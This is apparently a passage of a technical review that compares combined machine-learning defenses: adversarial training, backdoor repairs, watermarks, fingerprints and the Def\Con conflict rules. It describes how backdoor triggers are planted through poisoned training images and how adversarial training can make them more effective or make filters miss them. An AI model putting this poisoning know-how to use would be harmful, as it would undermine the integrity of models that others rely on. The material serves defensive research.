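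On the clothing pictures, adversarial training lost 4.0 points of clean accuracy and pruning lost 4.5, a difference well within pruning's spread. On the faces, adversarial training lost 6.9 points and pruning lost 14.9. Fine-tuning lost less than two points on both datasets. The pipeline stage doesn't explain this pattern. If fine-tuning is a during-training defense, losses on the faces in that stage range from 1.3 to 6.9 points. If it is an after-training defense, they range from 1.3 to 14.9 points in that stage.

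Adversarial training gave similar protection in every run, but the two backdoor repairs did not, so a defender who repairs one model can't rely on their average results. With five runs and a standard deviation of 37.83, fine-tuning's average attack success rate on the faces is uncertain by about 17 points. Pruning's average on the faces probably includes one bad run, since four runs near 0% and one near 40% would give roughly the same average and spread.

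The attack success rates on UTKFace are also hard to interpret because the dataset has only two classes. Even without a backdoor, a model might give the target label to about half of the patched pictures, so fine-tuning's 57% may be close to a full repair on average. Pruning's 9% may be partly due to the pruned model favoring the other label, which would fit its low clean accuracy.

The pruning results are probably optimistic too, because Duddu and colleagues chose the threshold partly by its attack success rate, which a real defender can't measure.

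### A wider comparison of backdoor defenses

Three defenses are too few to settle whether stage predicts accuracy. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments with backdoor defenses. Some used unpoisoned training data, which shows how a defense affects accuracy when there is no attack. The table gives the average clean accuracy across several network designs in the unpoisoned experiments on CIFAR-100.

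| Stage | Defenses | Lowest clean accuracy | Highest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 12.6% (Metasift) | 69.2% (incompatibility clustering) |
| During training | 6 | 28.9% (Reback) | 79.9% (anti-backdoor learning) |
| After training | 5 | 3.6% (AIBD) | 82.4% (BadExpert) |

Clean accuracy varies by more than 50 points within each stage, far more than the best defenses differ between stages. Some of the low figures may come from poor settings, because Abad and colleagues did not tune the defenses' defaults. Results also depend on the dataset. Metasift did very poorly here but was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet, where it kept clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%.

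High clean accuracy can also mean that a defense does very little. With 5% of the training data poisoned, attacks still succeeded 87.9% of the time against BadExpert and 80.0% of the time against incompatibility clustering.

A defense's stage didn't predict how much compute it needed either. Three defenses, one from each stage, failed to finish within ten hours: incompatibility clustering (before training), PDB (during training) and AIBD (after training). Only about 5% of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed report running times, so defenders are rarely warned that a defense may be this slow.

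### Whether the costs of combined defenses add up

Duddu and colleagues state that the training compute and query time of a combination of defenses are the sums of those for each defense alone. This is a sensible first estimate, and it works when the defenses don't affect each other's workload. For example, fine-tuning an adversarially trained model on 500 pictures takes about as long as fine-tuning an ordinary model of the same size.

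Adding the compute that each defense adds or saves on its own gives the wrong total when one defense changes the size of the model that another runs. Suppose pruning deletes enough neurons to cut the compute for each forward pass by 20%. Pruning alone then saves 0.2 of an original forward pass per query, and smoothing alone, with 10,000 noisy copies and no denoiser, adds 9,999 passes. Adding both changes to the original single pass gives 9,999.8 passes per query, but the actual total is equivalent to 8,000 original passes, because pruning reduces the compute for all 10,000 copies. The sum would be right for pruning combined with DiffPure, as long as it includes pruning's saving, because DiffPure's purifier is a separate network that pruning doesn't shrink.

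Combining defenses during training can multiply the compute they need. If a defender doubles the dataset with generated pictures and keeps the number of epochs the same, ordinary training takes twice as much compute. Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 11 times as much as ordinary training by a simple count. Using both takes 22 times as much, rather than the 12 times that adding the two increases would give, because the program has to attack the generated pictures as well.

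Filtering has the opposite effect and reduces the compute needed for later training. The spectral signatures filter in the earlier example deleted 3,750 of 50,000 pictures, or 7.5%. Filtering and adversarial training would take about 11.9 ordinary training runs if their separate compute requirements were added together, but the combination takes about 11.2 because adversarial training uses the smaller dataset.

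When a detector and a classifier run at the same time on separate hardware, their computation adds up, but a query takes only as long as the slower of the two. If the detector takes 30 milliseconds and the classifier takes 20, the query takes 30 milliseconds, instead of the 50 it would take to run them one after the other.

### Data, access and retraining

Some defenses take little compute but need things the defender may not have.

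| Defense | What the defender needs | What to do if the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | The training data and a new training run | Usually retrain |
| Data sanitization | The suspect data, a new training run and often an estimate of how much is poisoned | Filter again and retrain |
| Adversarial training | The training data, control of training and a chosen norm and budget | Retrain |
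| Fine-tuning | The weights and trusted examples | Repair the model again |
| Pruning | The weights and usually trusted examples | Repair the model again |
| Input processing | Control of incoming queries and a suitable filter | Change the filter, if necessary |

Collecting trusted examples can take a lot of work. In their clothing experiments, Duddu and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 unpoisoned pictures. They knew which pictures they had poisoned, but a real defender would have to check. At five seconds per picture, checking would take more than eight hours and could still miss clean-label poison. Checking the 500 pictures that many other repairs use would take about 42 minutes. Not all after-training repairs need trusted examples, since *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) proposes one that needs no data.

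Before-training defenses can also be demanding. Abad and colleagues found that they often need auxiliary models, which the defender may have to train from scratch, or examples of poisoned data. Limited access can rule out entire stages. For example, a company that sends data to an outside training service may be able to filter the data but not inspect the resulting weights.

Getting published code to run also takes work. Sharma and colleagues tried to run the official code of 20 defenses for images, and six had bugs they couldn't fix.

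Retraining also changes the break-even calculation. In the earlier example, each new adversarial training run would take 165 million forward passes, including the ordinary part of training. A service with 1,000 queries a day would use 36.5 million passes a year for purification, so retraining every year would take about four and a half times as many. With a million queries a day, purification would use 100 million passes a day, so even retraining every two days would take fewer passes.

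## Rules that predict whether two defenses conflict

A defender who expects both evasion and poisoning needs at least two defenses, and the second may undo the first. Two defenses conflict if combining them makes at least one clearly less effective than it is alone; otherwise they align. Experiments are the only sure way to tell whether two defenses conflict, but they take a lot of training. The eleven defenses that Duddu and colleagues use form 55 pairs, and testing each pair five times on two datasets would take 550 runs. A rule that predicts conflicts from descriptions of the defenses alone would avoid most of that work.

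### The different-stages rule

The simplest rule is that two defenses conflict if they act at the same stage and align otherwise. The reasoning is that two during-training defenses, for example, both change how the model learns its weights, so they are more likely to interfere with each other than defenses at different stages.

The rule can wrongly predict no conflict when a later defense undoes an earlier one, which leaves the defender relying on protection that is gone. It can also predict a conflict between two defenses at the same stage that don't affect each other, but then the defender only misses a useful combination.

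*Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (Yaghini and colleagues, 2023), the fairness and privacy paper mentioned earlier, is one source of the rule, but its results don't clearly favor separate stages. In its method, FairPATE, many models trained on separate parts of a private dataset vote on labels for public examples. Noise in the vote protects privacy, and the method leaves an example unlabeled if its label would break a fairness limit. A new model then trains on the labeled examples. On face photographs, FairPATE was more accurate than a version with a separate, earlier fairness step when the privacy budget was large and the fairness limit was strict. In other settings, the two were about equally accurate.

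### Def\Con's four questions

Duddu and colleagues designed a procedure called Def\Con around two causes of conflict: a later defense may remove a weakness that an earlier one relies on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. For two defenses in a known order, the questions are:

1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defense change everything? A global change alters the model itself or every training record, while a local change alters only some records or predictions. If the later defense makes a global change, the two conflict. If it makes a local change or none, they align.
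3. Does the earlier defense rely on a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, they align.
4. Does the later defense remove that weakness, on purpose or as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they align.

Watermarks are the defenses that rely on a weakness. A model's owner can mark it by planting a backdoor, such as making it give a chosen label to any image with a white patch. If someone else's model gives those images the same label, it is probably a copy. The data watermarks mentioned earlier can also use backdoors.

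The table gives the answers that Duddu and colleagues use for their eleven defenses. "Weakness" here means backdoors or adversarial examples.

| Defense | Stage | Change | Relies on a weakness | Removes a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data watermark | Before | Local | Yes | No |
| Model watermark in the training data | Before | Local | Yes | No |
| Model watermark in the loss | During | Global | Yes | No |
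| Adversarial training | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Differentially private training | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Fairness penalty in the loss | During | Global | No | No |
| Pruning | After | Global | No | Yes |
| Model watermark in the predictions | After | Local | No | No |
| Fingerprinting | After | None | No | No |
| Explanations | After | None | No | No |

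The prediction watermark deliberately changes 0.2% of the model's answers so that a copy trained on them learns the same errors. Fingerprinting looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's model, and explanations estimate how much each part of an input influenced a prediction.

Three pairs show how the questions work.

**A backdoor watermark followed by adversarial training** combines defenses from different stages, so question 3 comes next. The watermark relies on a backdoor, and adversarial training weakens backdoors as a side effect, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. Szyller and Asokan (2022) had already found this conflict in experiments in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*.

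For **adversarial training followed by pruning**, the stages differ again, but adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness, so Def\Con stops at question 3 and wrongly predicts alignment.

**Pruning followed by fingerprinting** combines two defenses that act after training, so question 2 applies. Fingerprinting doesn't change the model, so Def\Con predicts alignment. In the experiments, the fingerprint still worked on both datasets. The average attack success rate on the clothing pictures was 61.36%, about five points lower than for pruning alone. Fingerprinting can't have caused that difference, which reflects the variation between runs described earlier.

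The different-stages rule gets all three pairs wrong.

### Three or more defenses

Duddu and colleagues check a larger combination by breaking it into pairs, and they reject the whole combination if any pair conflicts. For example, three defenses at three different stages form three pairs.

If one stage has several defenses, their order matters too. The procedure tries the possible orders, checks each neighboring pair with question 2, and discards any order with a conflict. It then treats each remaining order as a single defense and checks whether any defense at a later stage removes a weakness that one of its parts relies on.

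Suppose a defender wants to watermark some training pictures and also replace the whole dataset with privacy-preserving synthetic pictures. Def\Con predicts a conflict if the watermark comes first, because the replacement then changes every record. The two align if the watermark comes second, because it is only a local change.

Because question 2 covers only the later defense's changes, a stage can have at most one defense that makes global changes, and that defense has to come first. All five during-training defenses in the table make global changes, so under Def\Con, no two of them can be combined.

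Duddu and colleagues tested six combinations of three defenses each. They built each combination from pairs that had already aligned in experiments, and Def\Con predicted alignment for all six. The tests show that some triples work, but not whether Def\Con can detect a conflict that appears only when three defenses are combined.

One of the six triples combined adversarial training, explanations and a watermark in the predictions. Its robust accuracy was 79.37% on the clothing pictures and 39.21% on the faces, slightly better than adversarial training alone. But its explanation error on the clothing pictures was 0.96, compared with 0.12 for explanations alone, which looks like a conflict. None of the six triples included both an evasion defense and a poisoning defense.

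### Results on known and new pairs

Duddu and colleagues score both rules by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a rule's accuracy on aligned pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs. A rule that always predicts alignment scores 50%, however many pairs align.

They first used eight pairs with known results from earlier papers, then ran experiments on 30 new ones.

| Pairs | Rule | Aligned pairs correct | Conflicting pairs correct | Balanced accuracy |
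|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight known | Different stages | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| Eight known | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 30 new | Different stages | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| 30 new | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new, after tuning | Def\Con | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

For Def\Con on the new pairs, for example, the calculation is

(22/22 + 5/8) / 2 = (1 + 0.625) / 2 = 81%

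The paper's text reports that the different-stages rule got 18 of the 30 new pairs right, but its counts imply 16. Either way, the rule did worse than always predicting alignment. It missed every conflict, because all eleven were between defenses at different stages.

### How much the eight known pairs prove

Duddu and colleagues revised Def\Con while comparing it with earlier work, and the eight pairs come from that same work, so the 90% score does not come from an independent test. With only eight pairs, one wrong prediction lowers the score by ten points if the pair aligns and by almost 17 if it conflicts.

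One of the eight is the combination of fairness and privacy in FairPATE. Duddu and colleagues score both parts as local changes at the before-training stage, so Def\Con correctly predicts alignment. But their own definition gives synthetic data for privacy or fairness as an example of a global change, and they later call the before-training versions of both defenses global. If the later defense is global, question 2 predicts a conflict, which is wrong. Def\Con then gets three of five aligned pairs right, and its score falls to

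(3/5 + 3/3) / 2 = 80%

FairPATE is hard to classify because its noise affects every vote, while its refusals affect only some examples. It is also a single method designed to provide both protections, so it offers little evidence about whether two existing defenses can work together unchanged.

Def\Con's one acknowledged error among the eight pairs was predicting that differentially private training would conflict with the perturbation-based data watermarks mentioned earlier, which survive it. It predicted a conflict because Question 4 treats all watermarks as backdoors. Szyller and Asokan, who tested that pair, had also expected a conflict. They supplied six of the eight pairs and gave a plausible reason why each might conflict, but only three did, so a plausible reason isn't strong evidence of a conflict. For instance, they suspected that adversarial training would disturb a fingerprint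 by moving the decision boundary, but the fingerprint still worked.

### What the 30 new pairs tested

The new pairs are a better test, but many are easy to predict. Thirteen include fingerprinting or explanations, which change neither the data nor the model, so the other defense can't lose any protection. In six more, the later defense is the watermark that alters 0.2% of predictions. The later defense changes the model in only ten of the 30 pairs.

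Def\Con predicted nine of those ten correctly, including five of the six conflicts. However, all five combined a watermark with a later backdoor repair, which are almost certain to conflict. In four of them, the watermark was the same kind of white patch that the attacker used. After fine-tuning, for example, the patch triggered its chosen label on 10.18% of clothing pictures, which counts as success for the repair but failure for the watermark.

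The three wrong predictions were all conflicts that Def\Con had missed:

- a fairness penalty, then fingerprinting;
- a data watermark, then a watermark in the predictions;
- adversarial training, then pruning.

In the first case, the fingerprint test gave an average p-value of 0.68 on the faces, but identifying a copy requires a value below 0.05. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the fairness penalty moves the decision boundary too far. They tried different penalty strengths and fingerprint settings, and none helped.

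Tuning improved the combination of the two watermarks. On the face data, the watermark in the predictions had an accuracy of 78.10% alone and 62.26% when applied after the data watermark. The best of 18 settings raised the latter to 70.19%, which Duddu and colleagues count as resolving the conflict. The increase in balanced accuracy from 81% to 86% depends entirely on this pair.

Whether this was a conflict at all depends on the standard. Szyller and Asokan allow watermark accuracy to fall by up to 30 points, and clean or robust accuracy by up to 10. By those limits, the two watermarks aligned before any tuning. Duddu and colleagues count a conflict if any measure is worse than with the single defense on either dataset, but they don't specify numerically how close two results must be to count as similar.

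They don't seem to apply this standard consistently. After adversarial training, explanation error on the clothing pictures rose from 0.12 to 0.22, well beyond the variation between runs, yet they count the pair as aligned. Counting it as a conflict would lower Def\Con's score before tuning from 81% to 78%.

### Adversarial training followed by pruning

Only one of the 38 pairs combines an evasion defense with a poisoning defense, and it is Def\Con's most serious failure. The table compares the pair's average percentages with those given earlier for each defense alone.

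| Defense | Clothing: clean accuracy | Clothing: robust accuracy | Clothing: attack success | Faces: clean accuracy | Faces: robust accuracy | Faces: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.97 | 7.96 | 99.95 | 80.28 | 0.00 | 99.98 |
| Adversarial training | 86.93 | 76.59 | – | 73.38 | 37.38 | – |
| Pruning | 86.48 | – | 66.44 | 65.42 | – | 8.59 |
| Both | 90.39 | 46.00 | 79.68 | 80.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

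Pruning lowered the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy by 31 points on the clothing pictures and to zero on the faces. It also failed to repair the backdoor well on the clothing pictures, where the attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time.

Duddu and colleagues tried four weights for the robustness term in TRADES and varied the pruning threshold, but no setting removed the conflict. They suspect that some of the same parameters memorize poisoned examples and adversarial examples, so pruning away the backdoor also removes robustness. This explanation fits the face pictures, where pruning removed both, better than the clothing pictures, where the model lost much of its robustness while the backdoor mostly survived. Perhaps an adversarially trained network needs more of its neurons. Pruning the same number of neurons at random would help separate the two explanations, but the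 paper reports no such test.

The clean accuracy in the table is also hard to explain. Each defense alone lowers it, but combining them leaves it about the same as with no defense. On the face images, the combined model matches the undefended one on both clean and robust accuracy. Pruning may have undone the adversarial training almost completely, or something may have gone wrong in the experiment. Duddu and colleagues note that some combinations keep more clean accuracy than expected and say the reason is unclear.

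The attack success rate of 0% on the faces is odd too. A model that chooses between two classes and is right 80% of the time should give some patched pictures the target label by mistake. It can't be giving every picture the other label, because no attack could change that constant answer and its robust accuracy would equal its clean accuracy.

In the first version of the paper, from November 2024, Duddu and colleagues used PGD, a weaker attack than the AutoAttack variants in the final version. Robust accuracy fell from 84.02% to 59.12% on the clothing pictures and from 68.45% to 49.28% on the faces. The combined models had clean accuracies of only 71.39% and 68.59%, so on the clothing pictures pruning seems to have damaged the model in general. Sharma and colleagues later found the same conflict on CIFAR-10 with a different backdoor repair, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

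### The gap in the questions

Def\Con misses this conflict because none of its questions accounts for the fact that pruning changes the whole model after adversarial training has set its weights. Overwritten changes are one of the two causes of conflict Def\Con was built around, but question 2 covers them only when both defenses act at the same stage.

An obvious fix is to predict a conflict whenever the later defense makes global changes, whatever the stages. That would catch adversarial training followed by pruning. It would also wrongly reject four of the new pairs that aligned in experiments, such as a backdoor watermark followed by a fairness penalty. The result on the 30 pairs before tuning would be

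(18/22 + 6/8) / 2 = 78%

which is slightly worse than Def\Con's 81%. A better rule would have to predict which global changes do harm, and that probably requires knowing more about how each defense works.

Duddu and colleagues suggested something similar in their first version but left it for later work. They proposed checking what kind of watermark a pair uses, and whether both defenses depend on the same factor, such as the decision boundary or a set of parameters. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), the research group's own summary, still describes Def\Con without these checks and gives the original count of 27 correct predictions out of 30.

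### Pairs that nobody tested

Both rules predict a conflict for all ten of the untested during-training pairs mentioned earlier. In the first version of their paper, Duddu and colleagues argued that experiments would confirm these conflicts. Training for one goal and then another can make the model lose what it learned for the first, and switching between the goals every few epochs can push the weights in opposite directions. The final version leaves open whether experiments would confirm the conflicts.

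These ten pairs could change the results considerably. The table adds them to the 30 new pairs, before tuning, under the two extreme assumptions.

| If the ten untested pairs | Different-stages rule | Def\Con |
|---|---|---|
| All conflict | 64% | 92% |
| All align | 25% | 66% |

They would also be the first proper test of half of question 2. By the paper's scoring, none of the 38 pairs has two defenses at the same stage where the later one makes a global change. If FairPATE counts as global, it is the only such pair, and Def\Con predicts the wrong outcome for it.

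The paper's formal appendix states this part of the rule differently. In the main text, two defenses at the same stage conflict if the later one makes global changes, but in the appendix they conflict only if both do. For the earlier example of a watermark followed by a synthetic dataset, the main text therefore predicts a conflict and the appendix predicts alignment. The main text's version seems more sensible because the synthetic pictures may not contain the watermark, but no experiment in the paper settles which version is correct.

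One of the ten untested pairs is adversarial training followed by fine-tuning, and the stage of fine-tuning is disputed. Def\Con predicts a conflict at question 2 if fine-tuning is classified as a during-training defense, and alignment at question 3 if it is classified as an after-training defense. The procedure is the same either way, so at least one prediction must be wrong.

The experiments also cover only three of the six evasion and poisoning cells in the grid. Duddu and colleagues expect data augmentation, one of the defenses they dropped, to behave like a watermark in the training data, which would make it conflict with adversarial training. Under Def\Con's own questions, the two don't conflict, because augmentation doesn't rely on a weakness. That appears to be right in this case, since Rebuffi and colleagues improved adversarial training by adding CutMix.

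There is little evidence beyond image data. Duddu and colleagues also tried census data, but only four of their eleven defenses could be used, which gave two valid pairs. Both pairs aligned, as Def\Con predicted, but the second defense in each was explanations, which don't change the model.

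## What happens when defenses from different stages are combined

Def\Con predicts whether two defenses conflict, but not which one gets weaker or by how much. Finding that out requires experiments, and some of their results don't fit the reasoning behind Def\Con's predictions.

### Adversarial training with watermarks and fingerprints

Szyller and Asokan combined adversarial training with three ways of proving ownership. Their model watermark is a set of 100 pictures from another dataset, such as traffic signs for CIFAR-10, with random labels that the model memorizes. Their data watermark is a faint change to 10% of the training pictures. The third method, a fingerprint called dataset inference, measures how far the owner's training pictures lie from a suspect model's decision boundary. They trained each single-defense model five times and each combined-defense model ten times.

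| | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Robust accuracy with the model watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| Robust accuracy with the data watermark | 95% | 69% | 81% |
| Model watermark accuracy, alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Model watermark accuracy with adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Data watermark score, alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
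| Data watermark score with adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

With adversarial training, the data watermark scored below 0.01 on all three datasets, which counts as a failure. The model watermark survived, but adding it lowered robust accuracy by 17 or 18 points on the clothing dataset and CIFAR-10.

Watermarking a model reduces the robustness it gains from adversarial training, but Duddu and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both describe the reverse, writing that adversarial training suppresses the watermark. Def\Con is credited with predicting this conflict, but its reasoning would lead a defender to worry about the watermark and overlook the loss of robustness.

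The CIFAR-10 robust accuracies are almost certainly too high. Szyller and Asokan measured 82% at a budget of 10/255 with a small network, while the RobustBench record is 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Their PGD attack must have been weak, and a stronger one could change the size of the 17-point drop.

The fingerprint still worked after adversarial training, but it also wrongly flagged models whose owners had trained them on separate data of the same kind. A test with such false positives could stay positive after adversarial training without detecting anything real.

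### Why a planted weakness disappears

The data watermark works only if the model reacts to a faint change. Its score is the average difference between two losses:

score = average of [ L(f(x), y) − L(f(x + mark), y) ]

Adversarial training can erase the evidence that a model trained on marked pictures. That evidence is a score, calculated as the model's average loss on the original pictures minus its average loss on the marked versions. If those losses are 0.50 and 0.30, the score is 0.20. Adversarial training replaces every picture with a new worst-case version at each step, which overwrites the mark. It also trains the model to respond in nearly the same way to all small changes. If both losses end up at 0.60, the score is zero. Szyller and Asokan tried exempting the marked pictures from this replacement, but the CIFAR-10 score rose only to 0.004.

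Backdoor repairs cause the same problem for backdoor watermarks, as in the white-patch experiments described earlier. An owner can sometimes avoid this by planting a weakness that the later defense doesn't cover. Duddu and colleagues cite work by Thakkar and others in which a watermark made of adversarial examples survived adversarial training because its perturbation budget was larger than the one used in training.

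Whether differentially private training weakens a watermark depends on how the model learns the watermark. It cut the model watermark's accuracy from 97% to 12% on CIFAR-10 but barely changed the data watermark's score, which went from 0.202 to 0.19. The model has to memorize each of the model watermark's 100 pictures separately, which private training makes difficult. The data watermark survives because its thousands of marked pictures push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up.

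Szyller and Asokan report that training on the model watermark's 100 pictures without the privacy protection partly restored the watermark. Its accuracy rose from 12% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and returned to normal on the other two datasets. Whether the resulting model still counts as private is debatable. Separating the watermark pictures from adversarial training in the same way helped much less, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 69%.

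### The Landseer experiments

Szyller and Asokan tested six pairs of defenses, while Sharma and colleagues built Landseer to test combinations on a much larger scale. They started with 35 published defenses, but 11 had no public code and four worked only on tabular data, which left the 20 mentioned earlier. They got 14 of those to run and used 11 in the experiments. They replaced Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with TRADES because the original code used a software framework that was incompatible with the other tools.

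The 11 defenses gave more than 700 combinations, all tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small network. For each defense, the software compares a combination with and without that defense. A change of more than 2% in any measure counts as moderate interference, and a change of more than 5% as severe. To find the cause, the software then searches for the smallest combination in which the change appears.

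Sharma and colleagues compared their results for 15 pairs of defenses with those in earlier papers. Thirteen matched at least one earlier result, including the conflict between adversarial training and later pruning. One disagreement concerned adversarial training and dataset inference, which conflicted in Landseer but not in Szyller and Asokan's experiments. Sharma and colleagues object that the earlier paper gave no robust accuracy for this pair. That omission shouldn't matter, because dataset inference only queries the model and can't change its robustness. A more likely reason is that the two studies used different forms of adversarial training.

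Pruning a model after adversarial training conflicts with that training, but removing outliers from the data beforehand seems to work well with it. This makes sense because the outliers are removed before adversarial training has set any weights, so removing them can't undo its effects.

Sharma and colleagues report that both defenses improved greatly, but the outlier filter's improvement is hard to believe. They measure the filter by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it gives a random outlier a higher score than a random ordinary example. If they computed this from the filter's own scores, a later training step couldn't have changed it. The measure also doesn't show how often a backdoor would still work after training, so the result is weak evidence of protection against poisoning.

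### Order within a stage

Landseer also tested whether the order of two before-training defenses matters. Removing outliers and then adding a backdoor watermark generally worked better than the reverse. A watermarked picture is an outlier, so a filter that runs second may delete it. Here, 10% of the pictures were watermarked and the filter was set for an outlier rate of 10%, so it could have deleted most of the watermarked pictures.

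Oddly, the order mattered only when adversarial training or pruning followed. Perhaps enough watermarked pictures passed the filter for the model to learn the watermark in ordinary training, but too few for the watermark to withstand another defense. The paper doesn't report how many watermarked pictures were left after filtering, a number that would help settle this.

### Interference in 95% of combinations

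According to Sharma and colleagues, before-training and during-training defenses interfere with other defenses in more than 95% of combinations, but they count improvements as interference too.

Chance probably also explains some of the interference. When Sharma and colleagues checked whether published code reproduced its original results, they accepted differences of up to 3% as typical variation between runs, but a 2% change is enough to count as interference. Suppose each measure independently has a 30% chance of moving by more than 2% through random variation. A combination with five measures then has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of showing interference on at least one of them. Readers can't estimate the true rate because the paper uses arrows to show the direction and rough size of each change, without giving the underlying figures or the number of runs.

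Sharma and colleagues suggest that later defenses may combine better. However, their later defenses include fingerprinting and explanations, which don't change the model and so would combine well at any stage.

### A fingerprint that seems to raise robust accuracy

One Landseer combination consists of a watermark, outlier removal, adversarial training, MagNet and pruning. Adding either a fingerprint check or explanations to it raised measured robust accuracy by more than 5%, though neither can actually have made the model more robust.

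The software reuses stored results, so both measurements should have used the same trained model. If so, the difference must come from the evaluation. For example, a random attack may have done worse the second time by chance, or a fingerprint step may have passed on different test pictures. If the measurements used different trained models, the difference may come from variation between training runs.

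Duddu and colleagues found a smaller version of this puzzle. Their adversarially trained clothing model had a robust accuracy of 76.59%, which rose to 79.00% when they added explanations. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.3 points, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the increase. They tuned the attack separately for each combination, and perhaps the tuning worked less well on the model with explanations.

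Because these additions are useless, any effect they seem to have must come from the experiment itself. In Landseer, that effect exceeded the threshold for severe interference. Defenders therefore need repeated runs before relying on other changes of similar size in the same experiments.

### Does adversarial training make backdoors easier to plant?

Most of these experiments combine a defense against an attack with a method for proving ownership. A defender who expects both evasion and poisoning also needs to know how adversarial training affects backdoors, and the evidence on this is mixed.

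Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training makes backdoors easier to plant. They put a small sticker on 5% of the training pictures, all from the target class, and left the labels unchanged.

| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
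| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. A different defense, which trains the model so that its robustness can be proved, also made backdoors more effective.

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features a robust model uses. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore patterns that small changes can erase. If a sticker turns a pixel from 100 to 255, an attack that can change each pixel by at most 8 levels can't hide it. The sticker also predicts the target class reliably, so it becomes one of the best features the model has left.

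The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper recommended a narrower claim, that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the picture's class. That claim fits the contrary results in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), where the backdoor worked 100% of the time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. At the lowest level of poisoning, the adversarially trained model misclassified 7% of its training examples but only 3% of its test examples. It probably failed to learn the poisoned examples, and this failure would be easier to explain if their labels contradicted the pictures.

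### The perturbation matters as well as the label

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the result also depends on the kind of perturbation used in adversarial training. They added a small checkerboard to 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, again without changing the labels. With the usual L∞ perturbations, the backdoor became more effective as the perturbation budget grew to 12/255, where it worked every time. At 16/255 it almost stopped working, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

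Attacks that move pixels instead of changing their values worked much better against this trigger. They distort the checkerboard, so the model can't rely on its exact shape. Ordinary L∞ attacks worked well against a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image, but attacks that move pixels didn't. The table compares each method with random changes that reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount.

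| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Checkerboard | Adversarial, pixels moved | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Checkerboard | Random pixel movements | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture | Adversarial, L∞ budget 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

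A defender doesn't know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of attack in one training method. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. A repair by distillation on a few clean images left a higher attack success rate, 7.77%, but kept clean accuracy at 88.20%.

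The evidence that this defends against evasion as well as poisoning is limited. The L∞ part uses a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, and the comparison reports clean accuracy and attack success but not robust accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the model resists evasion. The journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* also concludes that common perturbations work only against certain triggers.

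### Backdoor defenses around adversarial training

Adversarial training can also weaken other backdoor defenses. Weng and colleagues tested two filters that remove suspicious training examples. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the filters found 81.6% and 100% of the poisoned images under ordinary training, but only 50.1% and 48.2% under adversarial training.

A repair applied after training worked better on adversarially trained models than on ordinarily trained ones. It reconstructs the likely trigger and fine-tunes the model to ignore it. With a complex trigger, the attack success rate after the repair was 39.3% with ordinary training and 1.2% with adversarial training.

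This seems to reverse Landseer's finding that filtering works well with adversarial training and later repair doesn't. But Weng and colleagues used poison with wrong labels in the ordinary training runs and poison with correct labels in the adversarial ones. Correctly labeled poison is harder to find, so adversarial training may not have weakened the filters. Their repair figures also cover only the backdoor, while the conflict Duddu and colleagues found was mainly a loss of robust accuracy. A repair could remove the backdoor and still destroy the protection against evasion.

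### Pruning that keeps robustness

Pruning may reduce robust accuracy because the usual methods choose what to remove by how the model behaves on unattacked pictures. A neuron that matters only for attacked pictures then looks unnecessary.

HYDRA, which Sehwag, Wang and colleagues published in 2020, uses the loss from adversarial training to choose which connections to keep:

min over m of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; m ⊙ θ), y) ]

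The mask m keeps a fixed share of the weights θ and sets the rest to zero. The method then fine-tunes the remaining weights with the same loss. A connection that helps only on attacked pictures now lowers the loss, which favors keeping it.

However, HYDRA is designed to make robust networks smaller, and this formula does not penalize backdoors. A defender could try adding the attack on pictures to a backdoor repair such as Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which already attacks the neurons. The repair would then need several more passes through the network in each of its 2,000 rounds. It might also need more than the usual 500 clean pictures, because robust training tends to need more data than ordinary training.

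### Several defenses against evasion

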